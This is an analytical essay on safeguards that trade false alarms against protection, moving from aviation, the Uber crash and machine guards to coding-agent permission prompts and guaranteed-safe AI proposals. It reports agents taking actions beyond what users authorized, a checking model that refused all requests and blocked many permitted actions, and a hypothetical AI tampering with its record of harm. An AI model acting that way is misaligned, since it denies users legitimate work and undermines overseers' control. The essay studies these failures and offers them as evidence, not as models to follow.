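The FAA restored MSAW at Guam on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the accident, with its settings adjusted to reduce nuisance alerts. Controllers still received about 18 a day, and the FAA continued to work on the problem. The sources do not give the number before 1995, so it is unclear how much the adjustments helped. The FAA made them in less than three weeks, after leaving the temporary suppression in place for two and a half years.

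The FAA also checked MSAW at all 193 sites that had it. Test flights at some of them revealed another unknown suppressed area in Florence, South Carolina. The new standards still let a facility suppress terrain alerts near an airport, but normally only within 5 nautical miles. A circle of that radius has less than a hundredth of the area suppressed at Guam. Facilities must keep the suppressed areas around smaller airports as small as possible and may use them only if nothing else controls the nuisance alerts.

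These rules allow some suppression, which is necessary because an altitude warning that stayed on until touchdown would go off at every landing. They limit how much a facility can suppress without approval, and regular tests make suppressed areas easier to notice.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving software. A safety driver was supposed to intervene if the software failed, but she was looking down towards her phone. The official report on the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

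Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its label for her kept changing, for example from "vehicle" to "other" and back. *Blind Spot*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software restarted its tracking with each change, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

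The last seconds went as follows:

1. With 1.5 seconds left, the software took Herzberg for a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her.
2. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified her as a bicycle on a collision course and recognised an emergency.
3. It then held back from braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to confirm the danger and look for another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over.
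4. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had programmed it to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because of false alarms. The software sometimes detected dangers that did not exist, and without a pause the car might brake or swerve violently for no reason, which can cause a crash. *Blind Spot* says that Uber had disabled emergency braking altogether because it behaved erratically, but the NTSB's final account describes a delay and a limit on hard braking.

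At 40 miles per hour, the car travelled 18 metres during the one-second delay. It was about 21 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, if the car had immediately braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 10 miles per hour. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act, the speed would have been about 22 miles per hour. Immediate braking might therefore not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it much less severe.

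### False alarms from perception

The false alarms that Uber feared came from the software misperceiving what was on the road. No computer had replaced an exact safety condition with a stricter one, so the accident is not evidence of how much such an approximation loses. The loss is the same kind that the warehouse robot's inaccurate sensor caused. The accident is still relevant to bypassing, because Uber dealt with the false alarms by weakening the response to every alarm.

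Better perception can avoid this trade-off. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). A car travelling at 40 miles per hour covers about 70 metres in four seconds, and it can stop within that distance by braking at just over 2 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. A false alarm that causes gentle braking does little harm, so a system that detects danger early has less need to wait for confirmation. The four-second figure is Uber's own estimate, made after the accident for a case its engineers already knew about.

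### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's modifications disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber cited technical incompatibility, saying that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not at the time build its software on top of Volvo's braking system. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

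False alarms therefore explain the one-second pause but are not the documented reason for switching off Volvo's system. Interference between the radars might also have caused false alarms, but the fault would then have come from using the radars together, not from Volvo's system itself. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, and the car did not hit the pedestrian in most of the simulations.

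With Volvo's system off and Uber's own response delayed, the safety driver was the last safeguard. Less than five months before the accident, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. As at Guam, several layers of protection had weakened for separate reasons. Uber's test division also had no formal safety plan, so nobody was formally responsible for checking whether the remaining layers were enough.

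### Defeated guards on industrial machines

Two accidents cannot show how often people bypass safeguards. The best-known figures come from German accident insurers, who have studied protective devices on machines, such as a guard door that stops the machine when someone opens it. Workers can bypass such a device by removing it or by bridging its switch so the machine runs with the door open.

Accident investigations had suggested that bypassing protective devices on machinery was common, but there were no reliable estimates and the motives were unclear. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) consulted about 1,000 workplace safety experts for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. The experts' answers implied that people had tampered with the protective devices on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or temporarily, according to the website of the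 DGUV, the umbrella association of German accident insurers. Reasons included making the work simpler or faster.

Later sources have cited the figure less precisely. The International Social Security Association (ISSA) describes it as the share of safety devices on metalworking machines. That is a different quantity, because one machine can have several devices and metalworking is only one industry.

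Between late 2019 and summer 2022, the insurers' research institute conducted another survey, with 839 participants. According to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), the survey found that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines, that company managers mostly tolerate the tampering, and that it causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal.

The fall from 37 per cent to just over a quarter may not reflect a real improvement. Both figures are estimates by safety specialists, not counts from inspections. For the later survey, the DGUV recruited participants at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media, and the questionnaire took less than five minutes. People who had seen a lot of tampering may have been more willing to take part, while the estimates would miss any tampering that workers hid from safety specialists. The surveys are good evidence that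 tampering is widespread, but they cannot show exactly how common it is or how that has changed.

The reasons people bypass guards show how designers contribute to the problem. People often defeat guards while setting up a machine, converting it for another product or looking for a fault. An important reason is that they cannot see the process well enough with the guard in place. According to the DGUV's project summary, some maintenance is impossible without bypassing the protective device. In such cases the safeguard is like a shield that blocks every action, and the worker must either leave the job undone or defeat the guard. A special mode in which the machine runs slowly with the door open would allow the work and keep some of the protection.

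Saving time is a different motive, because a guard that is only as strict as safety requires can still slow people down. Even a perfect safeguard would therefore not end all tampering. The surveys do not separate guards that are stricter than necessary from guards that are merely inconvenient, so they support the general claim that burdensome safeguards lead people to bypass them, but not the narrower claim that conservative approximations do.

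### A safeguard designed not to get in the way

The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, and they treated interference with the pilot as a safety problem from the start. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that intervened whenever an aircraft came close to the ground would be useless to them. The developers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

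The system works much like a shield with a backup controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. As long as the manoeuvre would clear the ground, the pilot can fly freely. When almost no margin is left, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system at any time.

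An automatic system can wait until the last seconds to intervene because it acts by itself. At Guam, a warning had to pass through two controllers before it reached the crew, so it had to come about a minute early. Flight 801 covered about 2.4 nautical miles in 64 seconds. Many aircraft that are too low at such a distance will still correct their course, and each one that does so after an alert adds to the count of nuisance alerts. In the last seconds, an automatic system has far fewer of these cases to misclassify.

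The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014, and by mid-2019 the Air Force credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. In some of these, the pilot had lost consciousness during a hard turn and could not have responded to a warning. The number of saves measures only how well the system meets the third requirement. Judging the second would require counting how often the system intervened per hour flown when the pilot was in full control, and how often pilots turned it off.

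Because of this order of priorities, recovery starts at the last moment. If the map is wrong or the aircraft responds more slowly than predicted, a recovery this late may fail where an earlier one would have succeeded. The designers accepted this risk because a system cannot prevent crashes if pilots have switched it off.

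## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Unlike the F-16's designers, Anthropic began with a rule that interrupted users of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a permission prompt before almost every change. It replaced this default in 2026 after finding that many users approved nearly everything or had turned the prompts off.

### Asking before every change

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Most of these commands are harmless, but some can delete a database or send passwords to a stranger. No checker can always tell which commands are harmful, because a command can start any program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so its effect depends on the code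 in the script.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude Code's original default as "purposefully conservative", with a prompt asking the user to approve every file change and every shell command. The exact rule is slightly looser. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs a fixed list of read-only commands, such as file searches, without a prompt. It asks about any command it cannot fully parse and any command longer than 10,000 characters.

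Permission prompts work like a conservative approximation. The specification φ requires that an action do no harm the user would object to, and φ′ requires that the action be on a short list of harmless ones. Running a project's tests is nearly always safe but is not on the list, so the agent asks the user for permission. The main drawback is that a user cannot start a large task and walk away, because the agent soon stops and waits for an answer.

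Like a shield or the eBPF verifier, Claude Code stops at an action it cannot show to be safe, but it runs the action if the user approves. The protection is therefore only as good as the user's judgement, and nobody can prove that the user will judge correctly. Nobody has written down the safety specification φ either. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whose file it is and what the user wanted.

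### How users answered

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives figures on what users did:

- They approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. They approved only 61 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed.
- In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks.
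- 62 per cent had used the bypass mode, which skips the prompts, or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one prompt in a thousand concerned a dangerous command, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, and one who read none would approve 100 per cent. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is also weak evidence, because a user may reject a plan just to try another approach.

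The figures for standing permissions mix different kinds of decisions. Exempting the command that runs a project's tests gives up little protection and avoids many needless prompts, but allowing any Python program effectively removes the check on shell commands, since such a program can do almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow every shell command outright and another 43 per cent have rules that are practically equivalent, though its wording is unclear about whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The 62 per cent also includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once for something harmless.

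Some of the sessions in bypass mode may also be reasonable. Anthropic's documentation recommends the mode only in isolated environments, where the agent cannot cause damage, and the 25 per cent figure includes any sessions run this way.

The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub and found broad permissions in many of them. Without asking, the agent could run any Python program in 14.5 per cent of the files and delete files in 22.2 per cent. Only 1.1 per cent contained a rule that forbade anything. Developers do not usually publish these files, so the sample may not be typical.

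### One dangerous command per tester

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

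The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier answers in the user's place, and it stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The overlap follows from the published totals:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
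| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the late group. Anthropic does not say whether the position of the dangerous command was random.

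The testers had no work of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than developers on a real project, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to justify a new default that lets its agents work longer without interruption. The article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. A result as low as 13.6 per cent is still strong evidence that many people approve prompts without reading them, but the exact figure may not apply to real work.

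Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on more sensitive systems.

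### Fatigue and other reasons

Independent researchers have also found signs of approval fatigue, mostly by asking people about their habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts, and 3 said they read them carefully.

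Volunteers in both studies described their own behaviour, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment were at all typical, far fewer than 47.7 per cent of users read every prompt carefully.

The survey also found reasons unrelated to fatigue. Of the respondents, 82.2 per cent were more willing to grant a permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 57 per cent if they trusted the tool or its maker. One interviewee described skipping review altogether with three hours left before a deadline. These reasons call for different remedies, since showing fewer prompts would help someone who is tired of them but might not stop someone in a hurry from skipping the few that remain.

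Usage data also show growing trust. In a study Anthropic released in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share rose steadily with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have stopped approving each step and started supervising the work as a whole.

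Poor prompts are another cause. Most agents in commercial use show the user a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions by agents that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests were unsafe. Participants approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 24 per cent when they saw the user's original instructions and a summary of what the action would lead to.

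The fuller prompt made participants more accurate, but it roughly doubled the median time per decision, from 16 to 33 seconds. Someone who answered a hundred such prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Participants also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests, 86 per cent instead of 92.

Prompting people less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven, compared with 53.9 per cent in a group where a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants. A third group first set standing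 rules for types of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts than the first group but approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, while the first group approved 40 per cent.

The 59.6 per cent is far above the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study, although the excessive actions behind it were mostly much less dangerous. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. None of these independent studies followed developers through a long working session, so Anthropic's experiment is the only evidence for the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

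*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of the incidents and uninformative prompts to 31. According to the paper, users choose automatic approval because they can face hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports cannot show how often bypassing prompts leads to harm, because people do not report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

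### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer versions of Claude Code generally start in auto mode in the terminal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the March version handled an action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything went ahead, as did edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later.
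2. For most other actions, a language model gave a quick yes or no. Its instructions told it to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer was to block, the model considered the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and made the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent looked for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turned to the user.

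The model received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not use them to get an action approved.

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: ordinary actions from its employees' work, real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and artificial data thefts.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
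|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage cut false rejections to about a twentieth of their earlier level but let through more than twice as many overreaching actions. In a session with 200 ordinary actions, the quick first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, close to the limit of 20 at which the software turns to the user, while both stages together would wrongly block about one. Anthropic wanted a replacement for the bypass mode, and people who had switched off the prompts to avoid interruptions would probably not have accepted 17 needless blocks. Uber had made a similar trade-off with its one-second braking delay.

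Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on critical systems. The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it represents only about 9 of 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

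Even the cautious first stage is not strictly a conservative approximation, because it lets some harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether code is about to go to a public site. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested it with artificial attacks, and the share that got through fell from 12 to 7 per cent after the improvements.

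### Limits that the user never stated

An independent test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. For each task, an answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions outside the list and blocked 19 of the 52 within it. Codex approved 78 of 84 actions outside the list, and Qwen Code approved 28 of 35.

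These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Most of Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary actions were probably routine, whereas nearly every action in this test deleted, stopped or restarted something. Many requests were also deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete several projects' old files without mentioning that only the user's own files should go. Of the 143 excessive actions by the three agents, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read, so the classifier was enforcing a specification it had not been given.

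To measure the effect of the missing rules, Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits to each request and had the classifiers judge the same actions again. The table gives the error rates before and after this change. The "before" rates differ slightly from those in the original runs because the classifiers do not always give the same answer. For example, Claude Code's classifier approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

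| Agent | Excessive actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three agents, whereas Anthropic's second stage had reduced one but increased the other. Using a stronger model did not reduce both. When Claude Opus 5.5 did the checking in Claude Code, the number of excessive actions approved fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

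The agents also behaved better with clear limits. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an excessive action. But Yang and colleagues wrote these sentences from the answer key, so the sentences stated exactly the rules that mattered. A real user would have to think of the right limits before the agent starts work.

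## Proposals to bound the harm done by general AI systems

The classifiers in coding agents have measured error rates, but those rates aren't guaranteed to hold, because the next harmful action may be unlike any in the tests. For AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, some researchers want a guard that allows an action only if a proof or calculation puts the chance of harm below a fixed limit. Nobody has yet built such a guard for a general AI system, so the evidence about how much usefulness it would sacrifice comes from theory, a small simulation and tests of guards without guarantees.

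### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. If the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, the AI system can remain a black box, so nobody has to verify a network far larger than today's verifiers can handle.

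Each part can introduce conservative approximation. The world model should cover every effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, overapproximate it by allowing for everything that could happen and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people this way because they are too complex to predict. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. A household robot carrying hot water would have to be safe even if a resident suddenly stepped backwards into its path. If this resident would never do that, the verifier rejects some plans that are in fact safe.

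The specification can also be stricter than necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention deliberately "conservative" conditions, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. That condition rules out any agent whose job is to change something in the world.

The verifier adds its own margin, as it does with neural networks, because it rejects a safe system if it cannot prove that the chance of failure is low enough.

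### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

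In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the pace of progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Using powerful AI with safeguards reduces risk much less if people can get the same abilities without them.

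Nora Ammann then took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It now concentrates on cybersecurity, where eight projects with £22 million are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

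Conservative approximation is still part of the plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' ultimate goal as being able to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. ARIA does not mention excessive false rejections among its reasons for the change, so the change is not evidence that such rejections outweighed the benefits of the approximation. It does show that the programme's leaders stopped counting on everyone to adopt such a guard.

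### A bound from the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guard can limit the chance of harm when nobody knows which world model is right. Each candidate model, which they call a theory, gives a probability for every possible observation and a probability of harm for every action. Bayes' rule weights each theory by multiplying its prior weight by the probability it gave to the data so far, then rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1.

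The exact condition φ is that the chance of harm under the true theory, τ*, stays below a limit C. The guard cannot check this, so it requires the chance to stay below C under every theory that is still plausible. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The guard uses the highest estimate of harm from any plausible member, even if most members give lower ones.

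To decide which theories are plausible, the guard ranks them by weight, from the heaviest, w₁, downwards. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, the nth theory stays in the plausible set if

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Let P(τ*) be the prior weight of the true theory. The theorem states that if α < δ P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

chance of harm under τ* ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory in the plausible set.

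Unlucky data can reduce the true theory's weight, but the probability that the weight ever falls below δ P(τ*) is at most δ. While the weight stays above that level, it is also above α, and since the sum in the definition never exceeds 1, the true theory remains in the set.

The theorem does not require the observations to be independent, so it covers an agent whose own actions change what it sees. Probabilistic shields also limit the chance of harm, but they need the true model. The theorem does rest on other strong assumptions:

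- The true theory is on the guard's list, which may be infinite but must be countable, and has a positive prior weight.
- The designer can set α low enough, which takes a lower limit on the prior weight of a theory that nobody can identify.
- The guard knows the weights exactly. A real system would have to estimate them, probably with a neural network.
- Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory gives its probability.

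If the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the guard can use a simpler rule that needs no cut-off. It picks the theory with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. With enough data, that theory's chance of harm is at least as high as the true chance, but the theorem does not specify how much data is needed.

### Three theories and one action

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and give an action a chance of harm of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5, respectively. The permitted risk C is 0.05. The second theory stays in the plausible set when α is at most 0.08/0.98 (about 0.082), and the third when α is at most 0.02.

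| Rule | Chance of harm used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.0117 | Allow |
| Worst of all three | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.05 | 0.01 | Allow |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.02 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Largest product (0.02 × 0.5) | 0.5 | Refuse |

The choice of α also determines how much the theorem guarantees. If the three theories started with equal weights, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3α, which is 85 per cent for α = 0.05 and 94 per cent for α = 0.02. For 99 per cent, α must be below 0.0033, and then any theory with a third of one per cent of the weight can block an action.

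If the weights are accurate, 98 per cent of refusals in situations like this are false rejections, because the action is well within the limit under the first two theories. In the other 2 per cent, the average rule would have allowed an action as likely as not to cause harm. Whether a refusal counts as a false rejection also depends on what φ limits. If φ limits the risk given everything known so far, the average is the exact check, and all these refusals are false rejections.

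Caution can also help when an AI system might tamper with the record of harm, so that harm occurs without appearing in the data. Until the first tampering, the theories "harm is what happens" and "harm is what the record shows" predict the same data, so no evidence gathered before then can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both theories probably remain in the plausible set. The guard can then block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

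### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a game named after slot machines in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms. Each arm has a known set of features, and a hidden list of ten bits determines which features count toward the reward. The agent learns about the list from its rewards, which include random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at the average reward expected from the best arm, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The danger of high rewards imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The game also ends after 25 rounds, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm.

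The table summarises the results of 10,000 games for each setting. A strict limit means a small C.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (knows the hidden list) | Almost none at strict limits, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Weighted average | None at strict limits, many at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
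| Worst plausible theory, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more or fewer | Similar to the average, sometimes higher or lower |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Many | Higher up to a point, until early deaths reduce it |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

Even the guardrail that used the true probability of harm failed at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each action separately. A 10 per cent risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

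The gap between the true theory and the average shows roughly how much reward the agent loses through uncertainty. The further drop for small α comes from assuming the worst, and it persisted at looser limits. The 1,024 possible hidden lists have equal prior weights, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and 95 per cent confidence requires α below 0.00005. The settings that left the agent room to act were probably outside that range.

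In a separate test, the bound held much more often at larger α than the theorem guarantees. But when an action's true chance of harm was 50 per cent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, and no one has yet proved a limit on how much this hampers the agent. They suggest, as one remedy, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Finding the plausible set is also much harder than estimating the weights, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

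*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In a later design, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a guard withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more compared with withholding it. The guard does not refuse an answer merely because the situation is already dangerous. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, so a rise in p from 1 to 2 per cent increases them by 0.70, while a rise from 30 to 31 per cent increases them by only 0.05.

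### The case for a cautious guard

The main argument for tolerating many false rejections is that people can reconsider a refused action but cannot undo a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues prefer to err on the side of prudence in safety-critical decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some AI systems to become at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear plants, and want to hold them to standards at least as strict. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

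High stakes alone do not require the worst-case rule, however. In the example with three theories, the average risk is 1.17 per cent, so refusing is the better choice if the harm is more than about 85 times as large as the benefit. A designer could get the same refusal by lowering the limit on the average risk to 1 per cent. The worst-case rule is more useful when the weights are unreliable. If the dangerous theory should have a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.02, the average risk rises from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the worst case is 50 per cent either way.

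Refusing can itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so a guarded system needs a trustworthy backup. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of their co-authors, describes a design in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead. The F-16's ground collision system gives pilots similar freedom.

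### Whether anyone can define harm

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to models, not to the world. The software of the Perseverance Mars lander had formal guarantees, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality.

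Dickson adds that some harms are hard to define. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a condition that forbids false statements would not stop misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, and warn that a measurable substitute may stop corresponding to real harm once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

Bengio and colleagues partly address the vagueness of "harm" by treating its different interpretations as different theories, so the guard does not have to rely on one definition. But under the worst-case rule, a single plausible interpretation under which an action is harmful is enough to block it, so vagueness makes the guard block more actions.

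The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how a conservative approximation might help. Dickson says that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the some 36 trillion cells of a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The reply proposes an easier test, which would reject a sequence if any protein of the virus could help it enter a human cell. The reply acknowledges that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. To reduce that loss, it suggests developing an antibody against each dangerous protein and rejecting only the sequences for which this is impossible.

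Even the stricter test is sound only for infection by a virus. Dickson mentions that someone could also insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, so the sequence would not need a protein to enter them. A test for every kind of harm from DNA would need a much broader model and would probably reject many more useful sequences.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticises work by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. Omohundro replied in the comments that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Certified training does this for image classifiers, but makes them considerably less accurate. Engineers who design systems this way still need to define harm.

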